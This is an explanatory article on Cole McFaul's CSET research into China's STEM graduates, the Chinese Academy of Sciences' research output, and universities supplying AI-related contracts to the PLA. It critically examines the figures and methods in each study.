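# Cole McFaul's research on China's AI research output and talent

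## McFaul's work at CSET and the 2023 count of STEM graduates

Cole McFaul is an analyst of China's science and technology system who worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University policy research center that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect national security. McFaul had left CSET by August 2026. According to CSET's profile page, McFaul was a senior research analyst and Andrew W. Marshall Fellow there, and had earlier researched China's international engagement at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Stanford University, where McFaul earned degrees in political science and East Asian studies. The Atlantic Council's biography, *Cole McFaul*, also lists a nonresident fellowship at the council's Global China Hub.

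Most of McFaul's works listed on the CSET page are about military AI and computer chips. McFaul has written on what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants to buy, on US export controls for advanced chips, and on South Korea's AI industry. The works that bear on talent or research output are a 2023 blog post on graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM); a 2024 report on the Chinese Academy of Sciences; a 2025 report on PLA contracts for AI, in which universities appear as suppliers; and commentary from 2025 on US science funding and student visas. None of these works counts China's AI researchers or traces where they go.

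McFaul's colleagues at CSET produced two widely quoted findings on talent. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021), published two years before McFaul's post, projected that China would award nearly twice as many STEM doctorates as the United States by 2025. The other finding, which Axios reported to a general audience in *International STEM graduates stick around the U.S* (2022), is that most foreigners who earned STEM doctorates at US universities between 2000 and 2015 still live in the country.

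### People trained, papers published, places of work

The Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026) calls STEM talent one of the "least systematically measured" parts of the competition between the United States and China. Talent is hard to measure partly because researchers can count three different things: the people a country trains, the papers its scientists publish, and the places where researchers work.

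A chemist who earns a doctorate in California and then returns to a laboratory in Shanghai adds to the American count of doctorates, the Chinese count of papers and the Chinese research workforce. According to SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), a brief from a Stanford center on China's economy, 31 scientists returned to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 returned over the whole period, more than half of them from the United States. Over roughly the same years, the share of papers in elite journals with a China-based author rose from about 4 to 27 percent. A count of doctorates from Chinese universities would miss the foreign training behind some of those papers. American totals, in turn, include some graduates who later leave the country. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that international students earned about 42 percent of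 US STEM doctorates between 2010 and 2019.

Figures on where people work can also change much faster than figures on training. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reports that a study by the think tank Carnegie China put 41 percent of the world's leading AI researchers in China in 2025, up from 27 percent in 2022, and 34 percent in the United States, down from 46 percent. Changes in the number of degrees could hardly produce such a large shift in three years, and Damien Ma, a co-author of the study, points instead to the appeal of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Universities also employ many of these researchers. Peking and Tsinghua top the study's ranking of workplaces, as Stan reported in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

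In research on the movement of scientists, a stay rate is the share of foreign graduates of a country's universities who still live there a set number of years later. In *International Comparisons and Global Competitiveness*, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US government's statistical agency for research, uses about five years for its short-term rate and about ten for its long-term rate. The rate measures only residence, so graduates who stay in the country but leave science still count. A talent program is a Chinese state scheme that offers posts, money or status to recruit scientists, often from abroad. Scientists also return home without one, so counts of returnees include people the programs didn't recruit.

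### The count of STEM graduates

McFaul's 2023 post is an example of the first kind of measurement. CSET published it after President Biden's October 30, 2023 executive order on AI, to update figures from a 2016 World Economic Forum report. The post uses "we" and CSET lists it on McFaul's page, so it is safest to describe it as a CSET count to which McFaul contributed.

CSET used each country's own education statistics for 2020, the most recent year available for all the countries in the comparison. It counted graduates at every tertiary level defined by UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, which covers the equivalents of associate's, bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees. It included only the fields that UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) class as STEM: information and communication technology, engineering, construction, manufacturing,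 natural sciences, mathematics and statistics. This definition excludes medicine and the social sciences. CSET had to use national statistics for China because UNESCO published no data for the country, as Buchholz noted in *Which countries' students are getting most involved in STEM?* (2023).

The World Economic Forum's top seven had been China, India, the United States, Russia, Iran, Indonesia and Japan. CSET found that Brazil and Mexico had overtaken Iran and Japan by 2020. The number of STEM graduates had grown since 2015 by about 26 percent in Brazil and about 30 percent in Mexico, but had barely changed in Japan. According to the post, China has the highest share of graduates in STEM, at over 40 percent, and Russia, Germany, Iran and India all exceed 30 percent. The share in the United States is 20 percent, lower than in Mexico and France.

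CSET's post gives the national totals in a chart. The commonly cited totals are 3.57 million for China, 2.55 million for India and 820,000 for the United States. They appear in World Population Review's newsletter *STEM, Arts, or AI?*, which names no source for them. They probably come from CSET's post, because they match its order of the leading countries and the newsletter gives the same shares for China and the United States.

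When these totals are divided by population, the United States rises from a distant third to second, almost level with China, and India drops to third. China has about 1.41 billion people, so its 3.57 million graduates come to roughly 2.5 per 1,000 inhabitants. The rate is 2.4 in the United States, which has some 336 million people, and 1.8 in India, which has 1.40 billion. China's total is 4.4 times the American one, but its population is 4.2 times as large, which accounts for almost the whole gap. The total matters more for staffing a large industry, while the rate per head is a better guide to how far a country's education system leans toward technical subjects.

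IndustryWeek's *The Countries With The Most STEM Graduates* gives the World Economic Forum's 2016 totals as 4.7 million for China, 2.6 million for India and 568,000 for the United States. Compared with the later figures, these totals would mean that China's annual number of STEM graduates fell by more than a million while the United States' rose by 44 percent. Such a fall is not credible, because Chinese universities were expanding throughout the period. Differences in sources and definitions are a more likely explanation, so the two sets of totals should not be combined to show a trend.

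The 2020 figures are also getting old. People's Daily Online's *China expects to have 12.99 mln college graduates in 2027* (2026) gives the education ministry's latest estimate for all fields. If the 3.57 million STEM graduates in 2020 were a little over 40 percent of the total, China had fewer than 9 million graduates that year. If the STEM share is unchanged and the ministry counts the same kinds of degree, about 5.2 million of the 12.99 million would be STEM graduates.

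### What the total contains

The count gives a two-year technical diploma the same weight as a doctorate in machine learning. Subtracting degrees at bachelor's level and above gives an estimate of how many graduates hold lower qualifications. Zwetsloot (2021) gives 1,886,000 STEM bachelor's degrees and 326,000 master's degrees for China in 2019, against 445,000 and 171,000 for the United States. Adding that year's doctorates brings China to about 2.26 million and the United States to 650,000. Subtracting these figures from the 2020 totals leaves about 1.3 million graduates in China, over a third of its total, and 170,000 in the United States, about a fifth. These proportions are rough because the years differ by one and the field boundaries may differ too, but short courses evidently make up a considerably larger share of the Chinese total than of the American one.

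At the bachelor's level, India awarded more science and engineering degrees than China in 2020. NCSES's *International Comparisons of S&E Higher Education* lists 2.5 million first university degrees in these fields for India that year, 2.0 million for China and 900,000 for the United States. The American figure is larger than the 820,000 for STEM degrees at all levels because NCSES includes the social sciences in "science and engineering".

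Graduates vary as widely in quality as in degree level. The USCC, a US congressional commission, concluded in *China Educating and Training Its Next Generation Workforce* (2023) that improvement had not kept pace with expansion, and that Chinese colleges outside a top few fail to develop students' cognitive or technical skills. Zwetsloot and colleagues are more positive, but about doctoral graduates. The 42 universities in the state's elite tier, out of roughly 3,000 universities and colleges in China, awarded 43 percent of all Chinese doctorates in 2019. Universities under the central government awarded 79 percent. Both assessments can be right because doctoral training, unlike undergraduate training, is concentrated in the strongest institutions. Even for doctorates, the evidence of quality is thin. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite studies in which most Chinese PhD graduates end up in jobs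 with little or no research, and add that fewer than half of American PhD graduates do research and development.

The count has no separate category for AI. It includes fields such as construction and manufacturing, and its information technology category covers far more than AI. CSET writes in the post's introduction that countries with more STEM graduates are "better poised" for breakthroughs in fields like AI, but the data do not test that claim.

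### Doctorates

Doctorate holders do much of the research, so their numbers indicate scientific capacity better than the total number of graduates does. These numbers also depend on the definition used, as the table shows. The figures in its last row come from *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank.

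| Source | Fields counted | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and colleagues | STEM with health sciences | 2019 | 49,498 | 33,759 |
| Zwetsloot and colleagues | STEM without health sciences | 2019 | 39,830 | 30,609 |
| Zwetsloot and colleagues | Science and engineering with social sciences | 2019 | 41,890 | 43,398 |
| NCSES | Science and engineering with social sciences | 2019 | 41,890 | 41,333 |
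| NCSES | Science and engineering with social sciences | 2022 | 53,385 | 44,739 |
| ITIF | STEM | 2022 | 50,970 | 33,820 |

China passed the United States in 2007 on the narrower STEM definitions. Including the social sciences, which are more popular in America, moves the date to 2019 or later. The table's two 2019 rows that include the social sciences give the same number for China, and the leader changes only because NCSES now uses the American data reported to the OECD. By 2022 China leads on every definition in the table. The United States still has far more science and engineering doctorates per head, with about 133 per million people against 38 in China.

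The official comparison stops at 2022 because NCSES's *S&E doctoral degrees awarded, by selected country* (2026) has no Chinese figure for 2023. It also can't be made for AI, or even for computer science, which China's statistics count as engineering.

CSET's older projection ran to 2025, when Zwetsloot and colleagues expected China to produce 77,179 STEM doctorates and the United States 39,959, including health sciences. In past Chinese data, every 100 students entering STEM doctoral programs were followed six years later by about 93 doctorates, so they based the 2025 estimate on the 83,134 students who entered in 2019. The United States publishes no equivalent data on entrants, so they assumed that its graduates would grow by 2.85 percent a year, as enrollments had. They warned that rapid expansion might lower Chinese completion rates, but also that many students finish in under six years,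 which would make the estimate too low.

In the series that includes social sciences, Chinese doctorates grew by 27 percent between 2019 and 2022. The projection's main series had growth of 12 percent over those years and placed most of the increase later. The two series cover different fields, so this is only a partial check, but Chinese growth does not seem to have fallen short of the projection. The assumption of steady American growth now looks doubtful for later cohorts. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) records a 9.9 percent fall in new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health in 2025. Total doctoral enrollment held steady, so a drop in degrees would take some years to appear.

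### Reuse in the press

The totals have circulated more widely than the explanation of how they were counted. World Population Review presents them as what each country produces "annually", without mentioning that they are for 2020. It also calls the STEM shares a percentage of "university degrees", although the count includes associate's degrees. A remark that China's leadership in AI is no surprise immediately follows the country's total. The newsletter also gives Iran a STEM share of 26 percent, while CSET puts it above 30 percent.

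The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay repeats much of this wording and the same figure for Iran. It credits CSET only for the separate doctorate projection, which it misreports by replacing the comparison with about 40,000 American doctorates with one to "countries such as India". Mani's *Top countries for STEM talent* (2025), a recruitment firm's blog post, repeats the totals but credits them to BusinessDay instead of CSET.

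Seasia's *8 Countries with the Highest Percentage of Graduates in STEM Fields* is more careful. It credits CSET, includes the year, specifies "tertiary" graduates, and treats quality and international comparability as open questions. But its list omits Mexico, which CSET placed ahead of the United States.

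## The 2024 study of the Chinese Academy of Sciences

*Fueling China's Innovation* (2024), McFaul's second work on the subject, turned from graduates to published research. It examined the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), a state body that runs research institutes, universities and companies and advises the government on science policy. McFaul wrote the study with Hanna Dohmen, Sam Bresnick and Emily Weinstein, all then at CSET.

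CAS reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. The study lists 115 institutes, which cover subjects from tropical botany to semiconductors, and three universities: the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS) and ShanghaiTech, which CAS runs jointly with the city of Shanghai. In 2023 CAS accounted for 28 percent of China's spending on basic research. Its scientists make up 40 percent of the principal investigators supported by the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state funder of basic research. CAS is therefore a large part of Chinese science, but its record can't be taken as representative of Chinese universities in general.

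### Two databases and two citation measures

Scientists at a CAS institute often name only the institute on their papers, so a search for "Chinese Academy of Sciences" would miss much of the academy's work. To find these papers, McFaul and colleagues used a different method in each of their two databases. CSET's merged corpus combines six sources, including Web of Science and OpenAlex, and covers institutions worldwide. There they used a CSET method that matches subsidiaries to their parent organization. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database of mostly Chinese-language papers, records authors' affiliations in more detail, so they could identify each institute's papers separately.

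| | Merged corpus | CNKI |
|---|---|---|
| Main language | English | Chinese |
| Years | 2010–2023 | 2010–2021 |
| Papers credited to CAS | Those of CAS and its matched subsidiaries | Those of the 115 institutes |
| Use in the study | Ranking CAS against institutions worldwide | Ranking within China, fields of research, AI papers |

Both methods miss some papers. The CNKI count leaves out papers by CAS's universities and some of its laboratories. The databases also define STEM differently, since CNKI's categories include agriculture and transportation, so the two totals should not be added together.

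The study measures quality by citations. A highly cited paper is one in at least the 90th percentile of citations for its field and year, and a top-cited paper is in the 99th. Papers need to be compared within a field and year because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more heavily than others. Both measures produce totals, which favor large institutions. About one in ten papers worldwide is highly cited by definition, so an institution with an average record could lead the world in highly cited papers by publishing the most.

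### Research output

CAS publishes more STEM papers than any other institution in the merged corpus, ahead of France's National Centre for Scientific Research and the University of California system. It also leads in highly cited papers, and its annual output of them more than doubled between 2010 and 2022, while the University of California's and Harvard's grew only modestly. CAS passed the University of California in top-cited papers in 2018.

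The growth looks less remarkable beside the growth in funding. CAS's spending on basic research nearly quadrupled between 2012 and 2023, with the largest increase at the end, from 36 billion yuan in 2021 to 62.8 billion in 2023. The periods don't match exactly, the amounts aren't adjusted for inflation, and papers lag behind funding, but nothing here suggests that CAS was producing a larger number of highly cited papers per yuan.

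The study also counts individual scientists, using the annual list of highly cited researchers published by the data company Clarivate. It finds that CAS had 39 researchers on the list in 2014 and 211 in 2023, second to Harvard. But Clarivate (2023) credited CAS with 270 awards that year and Harvard with 237, which puts CAS first. The study's summary correctly ranks CAS second in 2022, when it had 228 researchers, five fewer than Harvard, according to Laboratory Equipment's *The Most Highly Cited Researchers and Institutions of 2022* (2022). Clarivate counts a scientist honored in two fields twice, but this can't explain the gap in the 2023 figures. The 7,125 awards that year went to 6,849 people, a difference of only 4 percent, whereas 211 is 22 percent below 270. The two counts probably differ in which affiliations they credit to CAS.

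Part of CAS's increase from 39 in 2014 comes from Clarivate's list growing longer. According to Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2026* (2026), the company has recognized scientists with influence across several fields for nine years, which dates the category to 2018. That category accounted for 3,332 of the 7,125 awards in 2023. China's share of all awards rose from 7.9 percent in 2018 to 17.9 percent in 2023, which is better evidence of a real rise because both years include the new category.

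CAS has stayed in first place by award count since then. The 2024 and 2025 counts come from Clarivate's announcements (Clarivate, 2024, 2025).

| Year | CAS | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 228 | 233 |
| 2023 | 270 | 237 |
| 2024 | 308 | 231 |
| 2025 | 258 | 170 |
| 2026 | 264 | 185 |

Both institutions dropped sharply in 2025. Year-to-year changes can reflect Clarivate's screening as much as the science, because Clarivate excludes people whose publishing or citation patterns look abnormal. *'Hyperprolific authors' omitted from highly cited researcher list* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that Clarivate removed about 2,400 people in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024.

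### AI papers

Within China, the CAS institutes published the most STEM papers in CNKI between 2010 and 2021, with 178,318. Tongji University came second with roughly 50,000, and UCAS third. However, the CAS total combines 115 institutes, which averaged about 1,550 papers each over those twelve years.

About 13 percent of the institutes' papers, or 23,431, were AI-related. This was more than twice the number from Wuhan University, which ranked second. Eight institutes produced half of the AI papers. McFaul and colleagues name the Institute of Computing Technology, the Institute of Automation in Beijing and the separate Shenyang Institute of Automation as leading producers. More than half of what these three published was about AI.

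The study links this concentration to CAS's "One-Three-Five" rule, which requires each institute to have one research direction, aim for three major breakthroughs within five to ten years, and set five priorities every five years. The explanation is plausible, but an institute of automation would publish mostly on AI and related subjects under any rule, and the study has no earlier period for comparison.

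A more serious limit is that the study counts AI papers only in CNKI, so its ranking leaves out what CAS scientists and their rivals published in English, the language of the leading international AI conferences. The study is good evidence of which institutes specialize in AI, but weaker evidence of how CAS compares with other Chinese institutions in the most advanced research.

### Training and recruitment

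CAS also trains many of the people who write these papers. About 79,000 graduate students were studying at CAS and its universities in 2022, more than the roughly 62,000 professional researchers CAS said it employed. Students in UCAS's "two-stage" program take courses at the university, then do their degree research at a CAS institute, where they have access to equipment that few universities could afford. CAS ran 80 percent of China's large scientific facilities in 2016, including a fusion reactor in Hefei.

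Some scientists connect the two stages by holding posts at both a university and an institute. By 2020, USTC had agreements with 39 CAS institutes, and more than 30 institute directors and CAS academicians (elected members of the academy) were running its departments part-time. Several institutes also award graduate degrees, sometimes with a nearby university.

CAS also recruits established scientists. In the late 1990s it began a twelve-year reform, the Knowledge Innovation Program, after years of aging staff, poor facilities and underfunded basic research. The reform turned some institutes into companies, reorganized others whose research overlapped, expanded graduate training and introduced stricter evaluation of researchers. It also used the Hundred Talents Program, which is separate from the later Thousand Talents Plan, to attract leading scientists from abroad. The study gives no number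 of recruits and does not compare their work with that of scientists trained at home, so its data can't show how much recruitment, training and money each contributed to the rise in highly cited papers.

The system extends into companies. Students at USTC founded iFLYTEK, a speech-recognition company, in 1999 with a prototype from a university laboratory. The company's employees now serve as part-time doctoral advisers at USTC, and its founder and chairman holds a professorial post there. The university's holding company is iFLYTEK's fourth-largest shareholder, and USTC and iFLYTEK jointly built a national research center for speech and language processing. The US Commerce Department has put iFLYTEK on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations, for its part in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

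These arrangements show how CAS moves people between teaching, research and business. But iFLYTEK is a single, unusually successful case, and the study calls for more work on CAS's overall contribution to technology transfer. The study also doesn't report how many students finish their degrees, stay in research or leave China.

### Listed researchers per head

The study warns against comparing institutions without regard to size, but does not adjust for it. Its staff figures allow a rough adjustment. CAS reported 56,000 research and development personnel and Harvard 7,579. Dividing Clarivate's 2023 awards by these numbers gives:

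- CAS: 270 ÷ 56,000, or 4.8 awards per 1,000 research staff
- Harvard: 237 ÷ 7,579, or 31.3 awards per 1,000 research staff

Harvard's rate is about six and a half times as high, though the ratio depends on the inputs. With the study's own count of 211 researchers, it would be eight. *From Research Academy to State Venture Capitalist*, published in the newsletter Sinocities, says CAS has 50,000 researchers, which would lower the ratio to just under six. With the 2026 awards and the same staff figures, it is about five. Harvard stays far ahead in every case, so CAS ranks first on the list because of its size.

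Even at Harvard, 97 percent of the research staff would be off the list, so the calculation does not show that a typical Harvard scientist is six times as good as a typical CAS scientist. The staff figures may also cover different kinds of jobs. CAS operates large facilities that need many engineers and technicians, while some scientists who list Harvard as their affiliation may be employed by its teaching hospitals and missing from its total. Harvard's staff figure dates from 2019, four years before the awards.

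The mix of fields also favors Harvard, which is especially strong in medicine. In 2026 Clarivate gave 461 awards in clinical medicine and 118 in computer science. This mix makes the list a poor measure of AI talent, because computer science accounts for under 2 percent of all awards and many AI researchers would not fall under any other field.

The University of California is closer to CAS in scale and, according to the study, has a larger budget and more staff. Clarivate ranks the university's campuses separately, but together they had 266 listed researchers in 2025, according to UC San Diego, slightly more than CAS. The order at the top of such rankings therefore depends on whether a system of many institutions is counted as one.

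### From papers to scientific capacity

Chinese scientists have strong incentives to publish often. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that this has led to many low-quality papers, some from paper mills, which produce or place papers for a fee. *Behind China's retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives* (Sami, 2026) quotes Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of the monitoring site Retraction Watch, who calls the trade "literally organized crime" and traces it to careers that depend on counts of papers and citations. Chemistry World's *More than half of all retracted papers are from China, analysis finds* reports an analysis of 46,000 retractions that found Chinese institutions on more than half.

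Paper mills probably don't account for CAS's position. The worst retraction rates are at Chinese hospitals, according to a Slashdot summary of an analysis in *Nature*, and CAS consists mainly of research institutes. In its 2016–2020 plan, CAS also changed how it assesses its institutes, giving more weight to research quality than to numerical targets. CAS also leads in highly cited papers, and papers from mills seldom become highly cited without some manipulation of citations. A policy note from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument for China as a whole, pointing to its many papers in the most selective journals.

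Scientists everywhere cite colleagues in their own country more than chance would predict. In a country with as many scientists as China, this home bias could lift many papers into the top tenth by citations. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, compared actual citations with the number expected from each country's size and found that China had the largest home bias of any major country, in nearly every field. After correcting for it, they ranked China fourth in citations, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

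Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*. To estimate the share of domestic citations that chance alone would produce, they randomly reshuffled the citation links among some 45 million papers, keeping each paper's number of references and citations and the years of the linked papers. More than half of all citations to Chinese papers come from China, but much of this follows from the volume of Chinese research. The ratio of actual to expected domestic citations was comparatively low for China and had been falling. Two of the three authors work at CAS's own library, so it would be useful for researchers elsewhere to replicate the result.

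Their measure also tends to fall as a country's share of the world's papers grows. If a country produces 5 percent of papers, its domestic citations can be up to 20 times the expected share, but if it produces 40 percent, the limit is 2.5 times, even if its scientists cite no foreign work. Some of the decline in China's ratio may therefore be arithmetic. Neither study covers CAS separately, but the dispute affects it because the count of highly cited papers includes domestic citations at full weight. Clarivate's list is less affected because the company favors researchers with global influence over those with a mainly local following.

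CAS's results are also weak evidence about ordinary Chinese research. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) tracks the average field-adjusted citation impact of papers without foreign co-authors. In 2018 the Chinese average was about 15 percent below the world average, and it caught up only around 2024 or 2025.

The study's AI data are out of date. CNKI's records for 2022 and 2023 were incomplete, so the AI count stops in 2021, before ChatGPT's release and the wave of Chinese language models that followed. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* attributes the vast majority of generative AI development in China to the private sector. Companies have less reason than institutes to publish, so paper counts understate their contribution. CAS also contributes indirectly, through basic research, graduates and the companies it helped to start, but the number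 of its papers does not measure that contribution.

McFaul and colleagues caution that CAS's success in research output does not necessarily mean that China's model of scientific development works better than others. They point out that no CAS scientist has won a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, and that only 11 of 3,445 prestigious awards in one dataset went to researchers affiliated with CAS. Prizes often come decades after the work, so these figures mostly reflect an earlier period, when CAS had less money. McFaul and colleagues also see a conflict among CAS's tasks. Developing profitable products takes time from basic research, and an adviser to the state may oppose reforms that would weaken its own position.

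### CAS since the study

CAS is still growing by most measures. Its *Who We Are* lists 47 large research facilities as of July 2026, more than half the national total, and over 100,000 students at its three universities. The student figure includes undergraduates, so it is not comparable with the study's 79,000. CAS also led the 2026 Nature Index, which ranks institutions by their papers in selected journals, followed by Zhejiang University and Harvard, according to Research Information's *China extends lead in Nature Index global research rankings*. Nine of the top ten institutions were Chinese. The index changed its coverage and method that year (Nature Asia, 2026), so the new positions are not directly comparable with those in the study.

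The newsletter Sinocities cites the study on CAS's role in founding Lenovo, iFLYTEK, the supercomputer maker Sugon and the chip designer Cambricon. For research output, it uses the Nature Index instead. It describes CAS as a state-owned conglomerate as much as a research body. CSET records one correction to the study, made on October 25, 2024, to clarify how CAS, Lenovo and Lenovo's parent company, Legend Holdings, are related. Sinocities puts CAS's stake in Legend at 30 percent, which gives CAS an indirect share of Lenovo.

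## What military contracts show about Chinese universities

CAS and many Chinese universities also work for the PLA. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou used public contract notices to identify the PLA's AI suppliers. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian firms, universities and technology to strengthen its military. President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Officials now use the term less often in public, but McFaul and his colleagues see no change in the policy's goals.

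The study counts transactions between institutions, not graduates or papers, so it bears on talent only indirectly.

### How the study counted contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched procurement documents for Chinese terms such as "neural network" and "swarm", then classified each result twice, first by checking its title against lists of AI and non-AI terms, and again by giving the notice and a definition of "AI-related" to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model. Where the two methods disagreed, a person decided. The model also extracted the winner, the bidders and the contract's value, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

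Their definition of an AI-related contract is broad, covering anything that "may involve" developing or using AI, hardware that could support it, and the collection or processing of data, but excluding medical systems. The title keywords include "software", "server" and "data". A university with an AI-related contract may therefore have sold the PLA a simulation or a database rather than a new learning algorithm.

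Many suppliers belong to larger organizations, so McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent wherever the subsidiary named one, which left 1,560 contract winners. To focus on the leading suppliers, they used company websites and business registers to investigate only the 338 that had won at least two contracts. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions (mostly universities) and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. They did not sort the other 1,222, so the totals below omit universities that won only one contract.

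The categories also depend on what suppliers disclose. iFLYTEK Digital, which won 20 contracts, counts as a private company because it reports no state or academic owner. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK until 2021, when ownership passed to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFLYTEK executives. Institutes run by state-owned defense companies won 121 contracts and count as state-owned enterprises rather than research institutions.

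### Universities and institutes among the suppliers

Research institutions won 423 contracts, or 15 percent of all the notices. Most were small. Those with a published value averaged about $161,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned enterprises, and totaled $43.4 million. More than a third of the research institutions' notices gave no value. Private firms made up 243 of the 338 suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either research institutions or state-owned enterprises.

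The table shows a selection of the research institutions.

| Institution | Type | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| CAS and its affiliates | State research body | 92 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Seven Sons | 33 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Civilian | 15 |
| Harbin Engineering University | Seven Sons | 10 |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Seven Sons | 9 |
| Tsinghua University | Civilian | 7 |
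| Beijing Jiaotong University | Civilian | 7 |
| East China Normal University | Civilian | 5 |
| Nankai University | Civilian | 3 |
| Beijing University of Technology | Civilian | 3 |

CAS won contracts worth $19.8 million, almost half the published value for all research institutions. Like its paper count, this total combines many separate bodies, and 44 CAS affiliates bid for at least one contract. Two of the leading producers of AI papers in the 2024 study also won military contracts. The Institute of Automation in Beijing won five and the Shenyang Institute of Automation won four.

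The Seven Sons of National Defense are public universities that work closely with the PLA and answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. All seven won AI-related contracts, 114 in total. Northwestern Polytechnical, Beihang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology were among the 15 largest suppliers of any kind.

Research institutions other than CAS and the Seven Sons won about half of the contracts. The study's text gives their total as 224, but subtracting the contracts won by CAS and the Seven Sons from the overall total leaves 217. These 47 institutions averaged fewer than five contracts each, compared with an average of 16 for the Seven Sons.

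Most of these 47 are civilian universities, which McFaul and colleagues define as those supervised by the education ministry, a local government or another agency outside the security services. Universities that fit this definition may still do military work. Shanghai Jiao Tong has research agreements with state-owned aircraft and shipbuilding companies, and its president promoted military-civil fusion in a 2022 speech. Tsinghua has agreements with two state-owned aerospace companies.

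Other suppliers have less obvious military links. McFaul and colleagues compared their list with the *China Defence Universities Tracker*, in which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) rates the risk that Chinese institutions' defense ties pose to foreign partners. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, ASPI rated 29 "high" or "very high" and 14 "medium" or "low", and had not listed the other eight. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated "low", won a contract for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which ASPI had not listed, won one for a prototype that helps a swarm navigate. The tracker has since grown to more than 180 entities, so some of these ratings may have changed.

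McFaul and colleagues conclude that the civilian universities' contracts have clear military applications and are not for basic research. The swarm prototype fits that description. Other cases are less certain because the evidence is often just a project title. Beijing Jiaotong's contract, for example, is to analyze uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues write that this is "likely" meant to test the reliability of certain systems. Similar work also has many civilian uses.

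McFaul and colleagues also call civilian universities "emerging" suppliers, but their data can't establish this. The notices cover only two years, a set from the first four months of 2023 is missing, and there is no earlier count for comparison. Notices from May to December rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024 (the study gives 16 percent), but McFaul and colleagues do not report growth for universities separately. They also say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern they found.

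### Where graduates go

Earlier CSET research suggests that civilian universities' defense links are not new. McFaul's colleagues examined 2019 employment data from 45 elite Chinese universities and found that the vast majority of the civilian ones had some connection to the defense industry. State-owned defense companies directly hired 6,000 graduates from 29 of the universities that year, far more of them with advanced degrees than bachelor's degrees.

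Three quarters of these recruits came from the Seven Sons. If all seven are among the 29 universities, they sent an average of about 640 graduates each to defense companies, while the other 22 averaged about 70. The Seven Sons won a much smaller share of the military contracts, 27 percent of those that went to research institutions. The two shares aren't directly comparable, and the employment data leave out jobs in the PLA and in private firms that supply it. Even so, a civilian university can regularly supply the military without sending many of its graduates into the defense industry.

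The employment study also reports that 13 US technology companies set up joint training programs with the Seven Sons in 2018 and 2019. The programs were mostly for training teachers and developing courses in subjects such as machine learning and chip design.

### What the notices leave out

The PLA does not publish its classified contracts, and McFaul and colleagues warn that the public ones may not be representative. Universities that do the most sensitive work could be largely absent from the public notices. The 2,090 notices that list a value total $535.5 million over two years, while estimates of China's military spending are several hundred billion dollars a year. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* also describes official procurement data that conceals buyers' names.

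A notice records that a contract was awarded, but not whether the university delivered anything useful. It also lists no more than the three most competitive bids. Research institutions won 61 percent of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, but their real success rate is lower if they also made bids that ranked below third.

The data that McFaul and colleagues extracted identify institutions, not people, which is their most important limit for questions about talent. The researchers describe AI laboratories at Northwestern Polytechnical and Harbin Engineering, but they note in footnotes that none of these laboratories appears in the notices. The link between a university's contracts and its best-known AI laboratories is therefore uncertain, and the link to an individual student is weaker still. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts in two years and had about 79,000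 graduate students in 2022. Even if ten different students worked on each contract, more than 98 percent of the academy's graduate students would have had no part in the work. A graduate may also have left years before the university won a contract, or studied in a department that has never had one.

### Screening universities, fields or people

Most of the research institutions in the study are not under US sanctions, but McFaul and colleagues oppose blanket restrictions on research with Chinese universities. They think such restrictions could disrupt productive work and, if allies did not join in, isolate American scientists. They recommend sustained investment in detailed, evidence-based risk assessments, so that institutions can avoid helping the PLA while continuing "benign and beneficial" collaborations. This advice is sensible but general, because they don't define a benign collaboration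 or say how much military work should disqualify a partner.

In September 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party criticized federally funded research with Chinese institutions that have defense ties, naming Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its own with Tsinghua. Contracts that CSET later found confirm that both Chinese universities supply the PLA, but they do not show that the joint programs contributed to what they supply.

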